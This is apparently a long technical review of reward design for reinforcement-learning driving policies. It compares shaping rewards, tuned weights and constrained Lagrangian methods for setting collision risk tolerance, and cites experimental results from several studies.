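Knox and colleagues separate true rewards from shaping rewards using a rule that they trace to standard textbooks on artificial intelligence and reinforcement learning. The rule is that a reward should measure outcomes, and the learner should work out how to achieve them. Collisions, travel time and fuel bills are outcomes, while keeping to the middle of the lane is a behavior that usually leads to good outcomes.

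One way to apply the rule is to look for a situation in which a good driver would break the habit. A penalty for changing lanes, which one of the audited papers used, discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian behaving unpredictably. A good driver would change lanes there, so the penalty is reward shaping.

One could object that true rewards also conflict with each other. A penalty for fuel use discourages hard acceleration, even when accelerating would avoid a crash. Knox and colleagues reply that trading one true outcome for another can raise the total value of the drive, and that with sensible weights a small fuel penalty would never outweigh a collision. By contrast, a learner that collects more of a shaping reward can raise its score while lowering the total value. The reply depends on the weights being right, so the test cannot make up for a collision penalty that is too small.

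Shaping is attractive in driving because much of a trip's value arrives at the end, when it is hard for the learner to tell which of several thousand actions deserved the credit. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, show how a shaping reward can go wrong. A robot in a grid has to reach a goal as fast as possible. If it loses a point per step until it arrives, its return is the negative of its travel time, which is what the designer cares about. If it instead earns a point for each step towards the goal, it can step back and forth forever, collecting points without arriving.

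Knox therefore recommends writing the true reward function first, without shaping, and adding a separate shaping function only if learning requires one. The designer then plots the true return and the shaped return side by side during training, because either plot alone would mislead. If the shaped return climbs while the true return falls, the learner is collecting shaping rewards at the expense of the task. The rising collision weight produces a less familiar pattern, in which the shaped return stays flat while the true return improves by millions of points. Keeping the functions separate also lets the designer discount them differently. Knox and colleagues add that researchers should, if possible, use the true return as their main measure of how well a trained policy drives.

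Knox's slides list gradually withdrawing shaping among the methods that researchers consider safe, meaning that they leave the optimal policy unchanged. Knox also warns that the guarantees depend on assumptions and that even safe shaping remains controversial.

### How the audited papers used shaping

Knox and colleagues applied their test to all 19 papers in their survey. They were confident that 13 included shaping and that four, including the intersection paper, did not. Four of the 13 penalised distance from the centre of the lane. Others rewarded overtaking or penalised a car for crossing a lane boundary, and one penalised it for having its turn signal on.

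The remaining two papers were debatable. One rewarded a car for keeping right when no other vehicle was in the way. Some American states require this by law, so the reward may measure an outcome (obeying the law) in those states and only a habit elsewhere. The other paper penalised distance from the lane centre, but it trained a low-level controller to stay in a lane that another part of the system had chosen.

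The team studied eight of the 13 papers closely. None of the eight stated which rewards defined the task and which were shaping, added only to help the car learn, and none discussed whether the shaping left the optimal policies unchanged. Two acknowledged that they used shaping. Of those, only the racing paper mentioned a drawback, which was that its cars failed to take the best line partly because the reward held them to the centre of the track.

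Only three of the eight papers reported returns. Most compared their policies by other measures, which makes it hard to tell whether bad behaviour, such as frequent collisions, arose because the algorithm failed to optimise the reward or because it optimised a bad reward well.

The count of 13 depends on the judgement of researchers who were arguing for a separation and who call their classification subjective. The finding about the eight papers is firmer because it only required checking whether each paper stated a separation. The audit may also understate the mixing of roles. Knox and colleagues observe that the surveyed work dealt with the difficulty of learning partly through low collision penalties. A collision penalty passes the test because a collision is an outcome, but a designer who sets the penalty low to encourage driving is using it as a learning aid.

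### A penalty for danger before any collision

Penalties for dangerous situations are harder to classify. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues, 2025) presents such a penalty, drawing on the failures Knox and colleagues had identified in driving rewards. It gives the example of a car that rams an obstacle because waiting would lower its reward too much, and attributes this to rewards that penalise the collision but nothing in the approach to it.

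Their reward function gives the car 50 points for arriving successfully, or 25 if it ends up too far to one side. The car loses 50 points for leaving the road and between 25 and 50 for a collision, depending on speed. At each step of the drive, it gains up to 1 point for progress and loses up to 1 point for risk. Smaller terms cover its speed, lane position and comfort, and it loses another point for breaking a traffic rule.

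Half of the risk penalty depends on fixed clearances. It is highest when two vehicles are about to touch, and it fades quickly once the gap exceeds 2 metres lengthwise or half a metre sideways. The other half takes speed into account. For cars travelling one behind the other, it uses a clearance adapted from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a published set of formulas for safe gaps. The calculation assumes that the car in front brakes as hard as it can, while the learner's car accelerates for 0.3 seconds and then brakes gently. With the published settings, two cars travelling at 4 metres per second need a gap of about 4.7 metres. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty depends on the time until they would collide if both accelerated towards each other. It begins at seven seconds and reaches its maximum at 0.7 seconds. Only the most dangerous nearby vehicle counts towards the penalty.

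The team trained cars in the CARLA simulator to cross junctions without traffic lights, then tested them on three new junctions. They trained one car on the full reward and another on the same reward without the risk penalty. The density figures show traffic as a share of the maximum.

| Traffic density | Risk penalty | Arrived | Collided | Left the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | No | 64.0% | 35.5% | 0.2% |
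| 0.5 | Yes | 73.1% | 19.6% | 7.3% |
| 0.75 | No | 45.5% | 53.9% | 0.1% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60.6% | 30.5% | 8.9% |
| 1.0 | No | 36.3% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| 1.0 | Yes | 48.4% | 38.8% | 12.8% |

Abouelazm and colleagues report an average reduction in collisions of 21%, which matches the average difference in percentage points between these two cars. Relative to the starting rates, collisions fell by about two-fifths. The car's average speed hardly changed and it never ran out of time, so it did not avoid collisions by standing still. But it left the road far more often. Counting collisions and road departures together, failures fell by only 9 to 15 percentage points. The team describes the extra departures as a necessary trade-off between keeping a safe distance and completing the task.

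There is a good case for calling the risk penalty shaping. When a car passes close to another without touching it, the penalty is a hint about how to avoid a collision. Knox and colleagues classified it that way in their audit, where one paper's reward function penalised getting close to other vehicles and another's rewarded keeping away from them. The expected return also already includes every collision that close driving causes, so a separate risk penalty counts the same harm twice. With a true collision weight of 9 million, a one-in-a-million chance of a crash subtracts 9 points, several times what a crossing is worth, which discourages close passes without any extra term. In the 2025 reward function, a collision loses no more points than a well-centred arrival earns, and the risk penalty may be making up for a collision penalty that is too light.

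The road departures fit this reading. A penalty for being near other vehicles gives the car a reason to steer away from them, even towards the edge of the road. The penalty is 50 points for leaving the road and only a little over 25 for a slow collision, so a car that leaves the road to avoid a slow collision receives the larger penalty. Incomplete training could also explain the departures, and the experiment cannot separate the two causes.

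The original ramming problem also partly remains, because the speed term is another that rewards a way of behaving. It penalises any departure from 4 metres per second, so a stationary car loses 0.125 points per step. Ignoring discounting, a car that waits 200 steps behind an obstacle loses as many points as one that hits it very slowly. The team removed the penalty for running out of time so that cars would be free to wait, but the speed term still penalises waiting.

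The opposite case is that risky driving can harm people even without a collision. Knox and colleagues include passenger experience among the outcomes that a driving reward should measure, and give the example of a passenger frightened by a driver who brakes late. The passenger has a bad time even if the drive turns out to be safe. A cyclist also suffers when a car passes within centimetres without hitting them. Abouelazm and colleagues left perceived danger out of their comfort term because the risk penalty already covered it, so they treat at least part of that penalty as a measure of discomfort. And if the law sets a minimum following distance, a car that follows too closely breaks the law, as in the case of keeping right.

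A designer can separate true reward from shaping by imagining a close pass that is certain not to end in a collision. Any harm that remains, such as fright or a broken law, belongs in the true reward function at a fixed weight. The rest of the penalty stands in for the chance of a crash and belongs with the shaping. By that standard, most of the 2025 risk penalty is shaping, because its formulas describe worst cases, such as two cars accelerating towards each other, and nobody has calibrated them to how frightened people are. Passenger ratings would measure the harm more directly, although Knox and colleagues warn that surveys are biased and suggest looking at whether passengers use the service again. The designer could then phase out the risk penalty while raising the collision weight, and use the true return to check that the car still keeps its distance.

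## The view that one reward should be tuned until the car drives well

Engineers rarely write the two separate functions that Knox recommends. They usually adjust a single reward, a practice that Knox and colleagues call trial-and-error reward design. Eight of the teams in their audit explained in correspondence how they had arrived at their rewards, and all eight had worked this way, including the teams behind the intersection reward and *LeTS-Drive*.

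### How the tuning works

The procedure is a loop:

1. The team chooses what to score, such as progress, collisions and lane position, and adds the scores up with a weight for each.
2. It trains a policy on the total.
3. It watches the policy drive, or measures it in some other way, for example by the share of trips completed.
4. If the driving disappoints, the team changes a weight, adds a term or drops one, and trains again.

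The loop ends when the team is satisfied. Some searches are more systematic. *REvolve* (2024) used a grid search for its expert-designed driving reward, trying every combination of a few listed values.

These adjustments also change the risk tolerance. Suppose an engineer finds the intersection car reckless and doubles the collision penalty to 20. The tolerance rises from 0.11 to 0.22 km per collision. The retrained car hesitates at the line, so the engineer doubles the time penalty to 0.02 per step. That lowers the tolerance to 0.15 km, which undoes about two-thirds of the earlier increase.

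### The case for tuning

Designers can follow the advice to start by writing the true reward function only if somebody knows what it is, and Knox and colleagues acknowledge that nobody does for driving. They list eight kinds of outcome that matter, from travel time to effects on people outside the car, and found no research on how to measure whether a reward function matches the interests of everyone affected.

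Even progress towards the destination is hard to score. Suppose one car always stops halfway, while another completes half of its trips and cancels the rest. A reward for distance covered scores the two equally, although most commuters would prefer the second. The value of a half-finished trip also depends on whether the passenger needed urgent medicine or wanted a snack. Penalties for breaking traffic law are also hard to add up, because they include fines, hours in court and sometimes prison. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) finds that the reward terms in use vary widely and attributes this to driving tasks having different priorities.

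Designers also discover what they want by watching trained cars drive. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) trained cars for a racing game on the instruction to "win races while obeying standard motorsport rules and maintaining good sportsmanship". Few people could write a formula for good sportsmanship, though most recognise it when they see it. Ma and colleagues argue that users refine their idea of the best driver only by observing trained ones, and that a numerical measure of success can be as hard to write as the reward itself. A true reward function is such a measure, so it can be just as hard to write.

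Finally, passengers and other road users encounter the policy, not the reward. If the policy drives well, it hardly matters whether the reward described driving faithfully. GT Sophy, the racing program that Ma and colleagues used for comparison, beat top human players with a reward that specialists and game designers had refined over time. Rewards quite unlike GT Sophy's also worked. Across the rewards that Ma and colleagues generated, similarity to GT Sophy's was only weakly related to how well the resulting car placed.

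Watching the car drive also helps a team catch obvious faults. *DriveMind* (2025) found that a reward made up only of penalties produced cars that barely moved, and that another reward with large safety penalties often made them too cautious. A team watching the cars would notice both faults. Knox and colleagues suggest that tuning may explain why they found no catastrophic loopholes in the driving research, such as a car circling forever to collect progress rewards.

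A team that tunes its reward can still hold the car to a strict safety standard by testing the finished policy, rejecting it if it crashes too often, and tuning again. The risk tolerance is then part of the acceptance test, and the collision penalty is only a setting that helps produce a policy that passes. On this argument, the low penalties in the audit do not show how much risk those teams would have accepted on a real road, but the argument works only if the team writes the test down.

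### An experiment on overfitted rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) surveyed 24 practitioners and found that 92% had designed their latest reward function by trial and error. They suspected that this overfits the reward to the learning algorithm and settings used during tuning, so that it works poorly with others.

They tested this in a small game in which an agent moves around a square grid with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The true measure of success is the number of steps, out of 200, on which the agent is not hungry. A reward function for this game consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

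The team tried 5,196 such functions with Q-learning, training ten agents on each. They ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed during training, then changed one setting and ranked them again. Changing the discount factor gave correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 means that the two rankings are identical and 0 means that they are unrelated. Changing the learning rate, which controls how far each new experience shifts the agent's estimates, gave 0.11. A function's rank under one setting therefore barely predicted its rank under another.

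Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. The team compared four algorithms, including PPO, on 107 reward functions that experts had written. The correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.25. Over 5,000 games, one function kept agents fed for about 232,000 steps with one algorithm and 107 steps with another. For two of the four algorithms, PPO and the related A2C, the best reward was the true measure, which gave 1 point for every step on which the agent was fed.

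These results overstate the problem for a car maker in one respect. The scores covered the whole of training, but a company that trains in simulation cares mostly about the final policy. A reward that led to slow learning but an excellent final policy would have ranked low. Changing the discount factor can also change which behaviour a reward favours, so some of the disagreement comes from a change in the task rather than a poor fit between the reward and the learner.

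### What the experts did

The team then watched 30 people design rewards for the same game. They were one postdoctoral researcher, 17 doctoral students, five master's students and seven advanced undergraduates from four American research universities. All had used or researched reinforcement learning or had passed a course covering it in depth. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings, and thought aloud while working. Participants received $40, and the ten with the best agents were promised another $10. The first 12 struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 got a four-by-four one.

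The researchers checked whether each submitted reward described the task by computing its best policy and comparing it with the best policy for the true measure. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83% of the rewards passed, compared with only 47% when they were in opposite corners. The other 53% would have led even a perfect learner to do the wrong thing in some layouts.

The researchers also looked for overfitting among the 22 participants who had tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts. Of these, 15 (68%) had earlier tried a reward that clearly beat their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. One participant discarded a reward that scored about 138,000 with one algorithm and submitted one that scored about 1,000. But the threshold for "clearly" was only 20,000 fed steps over 5,000 games, or four steps per 200-step game, so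 the 15 probably include some minor cases.

Almost all participants (97%) added shaping, although every available algorithm could learn from the true measure alone. In 83% of the sessions, participants rated how good each situation was in itself, giving the best one 1 and the worst −1, and filled in the rest by feel. The transcripts suggest that many of the rewards failed for this reason, since a learning algorithm maximises the sum over all steps. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, as a modest reward for having drunk. The best policy under that reward is to drink forever, because an agent that stays at the water can collect 0.3 at nearly every step, up to 60 points in a game, while one that leaves for the food risks −1 per step whenever it gets thirsty on the way.

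Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards accumulate. One of them warned against giving points for standing at the water, but submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 points for it.

### From the grid to the road

A game with four numbers and a known measure of success is very different from driving. Booth and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one task, and that their method needs a true measure of success, which driving lacks. Professional teams also have far more than an hour. The study does not independently support Knox and colleagues, since Knox and two of his co-authors worked on it too.

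Still, both of its findings have counterparts in driving research. Jaeger and colleagues compared their simple reward for completing routes with Roach, the older reward under which cars got stuck. They trained five policies on each reward at two batch sizes (the amount of experience used in each update). The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, reduced for every infraction.

| Reward | Score with batches of 256 | Score with batches of 1,024 |
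|---|---|---|
| Roach | 34 | 2 |
| Simple | 21 | 38 |

A team would have kept the Roach reward if it tuned with small batches and discarded it if it tuned with large ones. The comparison covers only one pair of rewards, one of them designed by the team that ran it, but the reversal is too large to attribute to chance. It also suggests caution about comparisons such as the one in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, which trained a network on each of its two rewards with the same architecture and algorithm. The other reward might do better with a different algorithm.

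The mistake of judging single moments also appears on simulated roads. Under the Roach reward, a car earns points for standing still at a red light, because zero is the right speed there. That seems reasonable at any one moment, but the simulator's lights are red for a long time and green only briefly, so some cars learned to sit through the green and collect points at the next red. Most eventually stopped but still approached green lights unusually slowly. The audited rewards under which a crash scored better than staying parked have the same fault.

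Overfitting matters for risk because teams tune the collision penalty along with the other weights. If a car freezes with one batch size and drives with another, two teams using different batch sizes may end up with different penalties even if they agree on how bad a collision is. Neither penalty would then measure how much risk is acceptable.

### The kinds of tuning that Knox and colleagues accept

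Knox and colleagues object to tuning a reward when it changes the problem to suit one attempt at solving it. They accept tuning a separately defined shaping reward, because shaping is part of the solution. They also accept correcting the true reward after a designer learns something about the goal from watching a policy, as long as the correction reflects only what the designer learned.

An engineer might learn from watching a trained car that close passes frighten cyclists. Adding a penalty for that harm corrects the true reward. But if the engineer halves the collision penalty because the car never sets off, the change addresses a difficulty in learning, and collisions are as bad as before. The engineer can still lower the penalty temporarily, as shaping during training, while keeping the true weight unchanged.

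When a car drives badly, it is not always obvious whether the reward or the learner is at fault. Knox and colleagues suggest changing the bad drive just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then comparing the returns of the two drives. At the intersection, a car that waits and takes 15 seconds to cross, when it could have crossed safely in four, gets a return of 0.25 instead of 0.8. The reward already favours the prompt crossing, so the learner needs improving. If waiting through a green light gets a higher return than driving on, the reward needs correcting.

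Setting the risk tolerance separately still lets designers use most of what they learn by watching the car. A team can fix the trade-off between collisions and completed trips without knowing the complete utility of driving. The team chooses a number of kilometres per collision and recalculates the collision penalty whenever another term in the reward changes. In the earlier example, the engineer who doubled the time penalty could have kept the tolerance at 0.22 km by raising the collision penalty from 20 to about 29.

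Booth and colleagues similarly recommend defining two reward functions, one that states the problem and one that serves as a setting of the learning algorithm, so that researchers can tune the second and still compare results fairly.

### Rewards written by language models

Language models can now do much of the tuning. In the usual formulation, a model proposes reward functions, a learning algorithm trains a policy on each, and a fitness function scores the policies. The best reward is the one whose policy scores highest. This treats the reward purely as an instrument, as the defenders of tuning do, but it also requires a second function to define good driving, much like the designer's reward in the experiments of Sorg, Singh and Lewis.

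Some systems replace the formula with human or machine judgement. *REvolve* computes its fitness scores from human feedback. Ma and colleagues used no fitness formula during their search. One language model wrote ten rewards per round, and the system trained cars on five of them. A second model compared the cars using video and driving data, and a person commented on the winner. The second model agreed with human judges 74% of the time, compared with 79% among the judges themselves.

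The system selected rewards after short training runs and then trained the final cars five times as long. Knox and colleagues had worried that a reward chosen after brief training might fail with longer training, but the selected rewards still worked here. After four rounds, all ten final cars stayed within the limits on contact with other cars and time off the track, and three placed better than GT Sophy. Without the human comments, only three of ten cars stayed within the limits.

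Ma and colleagues set those limits by training five copies of GT Sophy and taking the longest contact time and the longest off-track time among them. This is a practical way to set a standard when nobody can derive one. It suits a game, but on a road it would set the acceptable amount of crashing at whatever the previous system did.

*Orchestrate, Generate, Reflect* (Peng, Xie and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to city driving in the CARLA simulator. Its system uses several copies of GPT-4o, a model that handles both text and images. One copy plans the current stage of training, while others write the reward as computer code and choose how much traffic the car will meet. The system trains with five combinations of reward and traffic in parallel, and another copy reviews the test results and selects the best policy to continue from. Training lasts 5,000 drives, with a new reward every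 1,000.

The rewards change as the car improves. In the published example from the first stage, the model recommended 80 to 100 points for arriving and treated collisions as a minor concern because traffic was light. This clearly resembles a collision weight that starts small, but nobody specified a true weight for it to reach.

Peng and colleagues define fitness as the success rate, the share of drives in which the car arrives without a collision before time runs out. The results below are for a car that had to overtake on a multi-lane road in dense traffic, with 100 test drives at each of the five stages.

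| Stage | Succeeded | Collided | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 31% | 24% |
| 2 | 57% | 30% | 13% |
| 3 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| 4 | 85% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 | 93% | 7% | 0% |

A car trained with the same algorithm on an expert's reward collided in 38% of drives, and the final car did much better. But between the first and third stages, fitness rose by 26 points while collisions barely fell. Nearly all of the gain came from cars that had previously run out of time.

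Nobody chose a risk tolerance for the success rate. Like the benchmark score in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, it counts a collision and a failure to arrive as equally bad. A policy that arrived in 92% of drives, timed out in the other 8% and never hit anything would rank below the final policy on this measure. The copy of GPT-4o that selects policies also receives the collision rate and a score for how the driving looks on video, so it may well select the safer policy. But nobody has written down how many arrivals it would give up to avoid one collision.

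Stating a risk tolerance would require one more number in the fitness function, the penalty for a collision. If that penalty were 1,000, so that one crash cancelled out 1,000 arrivals, the final policy would score about −69 per drive, which is worse than the 0 a parked car would score.

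## The view that the tolerance should be a limit and not a weight

Instead of deciding how many arrivals one collision should cancel out, a designer can decide how many collisions are acceptable and leave the size of the penalty to the learning algorithm. Collisions then count towards a separate total, the cost, and the designer fixes an upper limit for it, d. The task is to

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

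where J_R(π) is the expected return of a policy π and J_C(π) is its expected cost. Researchers call this a constrained Markov decision process. If each collision adds 1 to the cost, a limit of 0.01 allows one collision in 100 drives.

The main advantage of a limit is that the tolerance no longer depends on the rest of the reward. Under a weighted reward, a longer time limit or a new comfort penalty changes the risk tolerance without anyone intending it. A limit of 0.01 on the 0.02 km intersection crossing means about one collision every 2 km, however the designer scores time and comfort. A limit also saves designers from searching for new weights in each scenario, which is why Gao, Singh and colleagues (2025) adopted one for lane keeping in *CRLLK*.

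### How the algorithm finds the penalty

Most algorithms turn the limit back into a penalty, using a formula called the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d)

The multiplier, λ, acts as the collision penalty. The algorithm first changes the policy to increase L, then measures the policy's cost and adjusts the multiplier:

new λ = max(0, old λ + α × (measured cost − d))

The multiplier rises while collisions exceed the limit and falls while they are below it, but it never goes below zero. The step size, α, controls how quickly the multiplier changes.

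Suppose the intersection car has a limit of 0.01, a step size of 20 and a starting multiplier of 1. With invented crash rates, four updates could go as follows:

| Measured crash rate | Amount over the limit | Change in λ | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.11 | 0.10 | +2.0 | 3.0 |
| 0.06 | 0.05 | +1.0 | 4.0 |
| 0.03 | 0.02 | +0.4 | 4.4 |
| 0.005 | −0.005 | −0.1 | 4.3 |

Setting a limit resembles the rising training weight that Knox and colleagues propose. In both methods, a number in the specification stays fixed while the penalty in training changes with the policy. Knox and colleagues fix the true weight, so the designer knows the final penalty in advance, whereas a designer who fixes a limit d learns the final penalty only by training.

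The timing also differs, because the multiplier rises fastest when the policy crashes most, which is when a heavy penalty most disrupts early learning. If the intersection car starts by crashing on half its trips, the first update raises the multiplier from 1 to 10.8. At that crash rate, any penalty above 2.7 makes standing still score higher than driving. If the car then stops driving, it has no collisions, so the multiplier falls by 0.2 per update and takes about 40 updates to return to 2.7. A smaller step size avoids the jump, but the multiplier then takes longer to reach the required value.

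### A fixed risk or a fixed price

A policy that meets the limit gains nothing by becoming safer. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) applies this principle in its algorithm. When the expected cost is below the limit, the car explores only to increase its return.

Suppose one intersection policy crosses in four seconds and crashes once in 100 trips, while a slower one takes five seconds and crashes once in 1,000. Before any collision penalty, the faster policy has an expected return of 0.791 and the slower one 0.749. Both meet a collision probability limit of 0.01, so the faster policy is better under the constraint, even though it crashes nine more times per 1,000 trips. Under an ordinary reward, the slower policy is better if the collision penalty is above about 4.7.

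With a fixed weight, a collision counts as much as the same loss of progress in any traffic, so the car takes more risk where waiting would add little safety. A separate limit for each road keeps the permitted risk the same as traffic changes, but the progress the car gives up to avoid a collision varies. Knox and colleagues' argument supports the weight, because hitting someone is no less bad on a busy road. A limit suits an authority that wants to control how many collisions happen. A designer can also use both, keeping a collision penalty in the reward and adding a limit that applies however much progress the car could gain by exceeding it.

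### When the multiplier is an exchange rate

Under some conditions, the final multiplier equals the return the car could gain if the designer relaxed the limit slightly, divided by the extra collisions allowed. Suppose the best intersection policy under a crash-rate limit of 1% has an expected return of 0.700 before collision penalties, and a limit of 1.1% would allow 0.705. The multiplier is then 0.005/0.001, or 5. This reward subtracts 0.05 for each second of waiting, so at the limit the car accepts 100 more seconds of waiting, summed over many trips, for each collision it avoids. An ordinary reward with a collision penalty of 5 would make the same policy optimal.

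This result requires that the algorithm find the best policy for each multiplier, and that at least one policy have a cost below the limit. Staying parked is usually such a policy. The limit must also restrict the policy. If the best policy without a limit already meets it with room to spare, the multiplier falls to zero, even though collisions are just as harmful. This rule is called complementary slackness and is one of the standard conditions for a constrained optimum. *Safety Reinforced Model Predictive Control (SRMPC)* (2025) uses it to learn a different multiplier for each driving situation.

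The remaining condition concerns the available policies. An exercise in the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares a policy that has a return of 90 and a cost of 12 with one that has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. The budget is 8, so only the second policy is permitted, though ordinary reinforcement learning would prefer the first. With a multiplier of 20/7 (about 2.86) on cost, both score 55.7. If the car can choose between them at random before each drive, using the first three times in seven gives an average cost of 8 and an average return of 78.6. Each extra unit of budget then adds 2.86 to the return, so the multiplier is a true exchange rate between cost and return.

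Without random mixing, raising the budget from 8 to 9 changes nothing, because the riskier policy still exceeds it. The multiplier stays near 2.86 even though the extra budget has no value. Theory avoids this problem by allowing every random mixture of policies. A neural network trained in small steps has no guarantee of avoiding it, so a designer should not read its final multiplier as a measure of how bad a collision is.

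### Multipliers that swing

The same two policies show why a multiplier may never settle. Suppose it starts at 2.8 with a step size of 0.1, and the learner always switches to whichever policy scores higher. The riskier policy scores higher at first. Its cost of 12 is 4 over the limit, so the multiplier rises to 3.2. The safer policy then scores higher for two rounds, and the multiplier falls to 2.9 and then 2.6. After seven updates it is back at 2.8, and the cycle repeats. The average cost over the cycle is 8, which meets the limit, but in three of the seven rounds the learner uses the riskier policy. A designer who stops training in one of those rounds gets a policy that exceeds the limit by 50%.

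Real learners change gradually, which reduces the swings, but the multiplier still responds only after the algorithm has measured the violations. Some algorithms therefore also consider how quickly the cost is changing, as a thermostat might turn the heating down before a room gets too warm.

A limit of zero causes a different problem, because the cost can never be lower than zero and so the multiplier can rise but never fall. *Coordination Graphs for Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains groups of robots to avoid each other, sets a limit of zero and caps the multiplier. If collisions continue, the multiplier rises to the cap and stays there, so the cap becomes an ordinary collision weight that somebody has to choose. The paper's experiments vary the cap to trade collisions against how much of an area the robots cover.

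### Constrained driving experiments

Li, Kooij and Spaan trained cars in a traffic simulator called SMARTS on three tasks: overtaking on a two-lane highway, turning left at an intersection without traffic lights, and turning left at a T-junction. Both turns included a lane change. The cars received a small reward for progress and a large one for arriving. Each collision, departure from the road or serious breach of traffic rules carried a cost of 10, and the cost limit was 0.01. The team compared its algorithm, COX-Q, with four other constrained algorithms. The table gives the number of collisions in 2,000 test drives.

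| Task | CPPOPID | SACLag | CAL | ORAC | COX-Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | 331 | 194 | 186 | 97 | 99 |
| Intersection | 183 | 33 | 23 | 18 | 12 |
| T-junction | 195 | 55 | 36 | 28 | 21 |

ORAC had about as few collisions as COX-Q in overtaking but ran out of time in 887 drives, while COX-Q never did. The researchers attribute part of the high collision rate in overtaking to the simulator, in which other cars change lanes instantly and without signalling. They trained each algorithm only once per task, so small differences between the columns may be chance. All five algorithms use limits, so the experiment does not test whether a limit works better than a fixed penalty.

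By a simple count of violations, none of the cars met the limit. Each violation adds 10 to the cost, so a limit of 0.01 allows one violation in 1,000 drives, or two in the whole test. Counting road departures, COX-Q had 14 violations at the intersection, 21 at the T-junction and 103 in overtaking. Discounting makes the limit somewhat looser for violations late in a drive. Li, Kooij and Spaan did not expect the cars to stay within the limit during training. They set it close to zero so that the algorithm would keep reducing the cost, and they took the number from an earlier benchmark task, not from accident statistics.

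Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) compare a cost limit with a fixed penalty in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*. Their simulated car crosses a four-lane intersection without traffic lights, and its reward already subtracts 50 for a collision. One car learned from this reward with a standard algorithm, SAC. Another used the Lagrangian method with a cost limit of 0.2. A collision or road departure adds 5 to the cost, and driving close to other vehicles or the road edge adds smaller amounts. "Violation" here means a collision or another safety failure that ends the drive.

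| Traffic | Method | Succeeded | Violation | Got stuck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Fixed penalty | 75.4% | 21.1% | 3.5% |
| Normal | Limit | 74.5% | 12.4% | 13.1% |
| Dense | Fixed penalty | 61.3% | 35.3% | 3.3% |
| Dense | Limit | 67.8% | 23.1% | 9.4% |

In normal traffic, the limit mostly replaced violations with cars that got stuck. In dense traffic, it also increased the share of successful crossings. The results varied widely between training runs, and the comparison used only one fixed penalty. A larger penalty might also have reduced violations while leaving more cars stuck. The constrained car probably exceeded its limit. If each violation adds 5, a violation rate of 12.4% gives an average cost of 0.62 before discounting, three times the limit.

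Gao and colleagues tested their lane-keeping method in Duckietown, a simulator and set of small robot cars. They set a limit of 0.02 collisions per drive. Their two constrained cars averaged 0.17 and 0.05, both above the limit but below the 0.38 and 0.34 averaged by cars trained on a fixed reward. The constrained cars also travelled further on average, so they did not become safer by standing still. The multiplier update printed in the article has the wrong sign and would lower the penalty whenever collisions exceeded the limit. This looks like a misprint, because the article's Lagrangian leads to the opposite sign.

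Tightening the limit does not reliably reduce collisions either. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, wrote traffic rules in a formal language and added a cost for each breach. They report results in the CARLA simulator for several cost limits:

| Cost limit | Average cost | Collision rate | Final multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
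| 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.229 | 0.01 |
| 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.143 | 0.03 |
| 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.273 | 0.71 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.170 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.395 | 0.00 |

The strictest limit did not give the fewest collisions, and the car with the lowest cost had the highest collision rate. Chance could explain much of this, because each setting had only three short training runs and their results varied widely. But the cost also includes breaches such as leaving the track or the lane, so limiting it does not determine the number of collisions. With the limit of 0.02, the cost was twelve times the limit, yet the multiplier had reached only 0.03 by the end of training.

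Zhang and colleagues also prove a convergence result, but it guarantees only that training ends near a point where small changes no longer help. The error bound for the multiplier includes the largest possible gap between cost and limit, and more training does not shrink that term. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the trained car meets its limit.

None of these teams derived its limit from a real-world level of risk. The limits push the algorithms to avoid violations, much as a hand-picked penalty would. A designer could derive d by dividing the length of the drive by the chosen number of kilometres per collision. For a tolerance of one collision per 100,000 km and the 0.02 km crossing, d would be 0.0000002, far below any positive limit in these experiments.

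### Limits that hold only on average

A car can meet an average limit and still drive dangerously at times. If it refuses half its trips and crashes on 2% of the others, it meets a limit of 0.01 crashes per trip. A limit per kilometre driven would stop refused trips from lowering the average. A limit that covers several kinds of road also lets the car take most of its permitted risk on the roads where this saves the most time, which exposes people on those roads to more than their share of the risk.

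*Learning Safe Autonomous Driving Policies Using Predictive Safety Representations* (Keswani and Bhattacharyya, 2025) suggests how uneven violations can be across drives. Keswani and Bhattacharyya trained five constrained algorithms on traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, with a cost of 2 for each crash or road departure, but they give no number for the limit. The basic versions had average costs of 1.15 to 2.61 per drive, with standard deviations between 4 and 9. Because costs cannot be negative, a spread that large means a small share of drives had many violations.

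*Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) criticises the standard method for using a single multiplier in every situation. A network can instead learn a separate multiplier for each state, so that the penalty is high at a blind junction and low on an empty road. This addresses a real weakness, but it did not make the car safer when Li, Yu and colleagues tested a method of this kind, Feasible Actor Critic. In normal traffic, its violation rate was 13.6%, slightly above the single multiplier's 12.4%, and it got stuck more often, in 22.1% of drives.

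### Rewards that count progress only after safety

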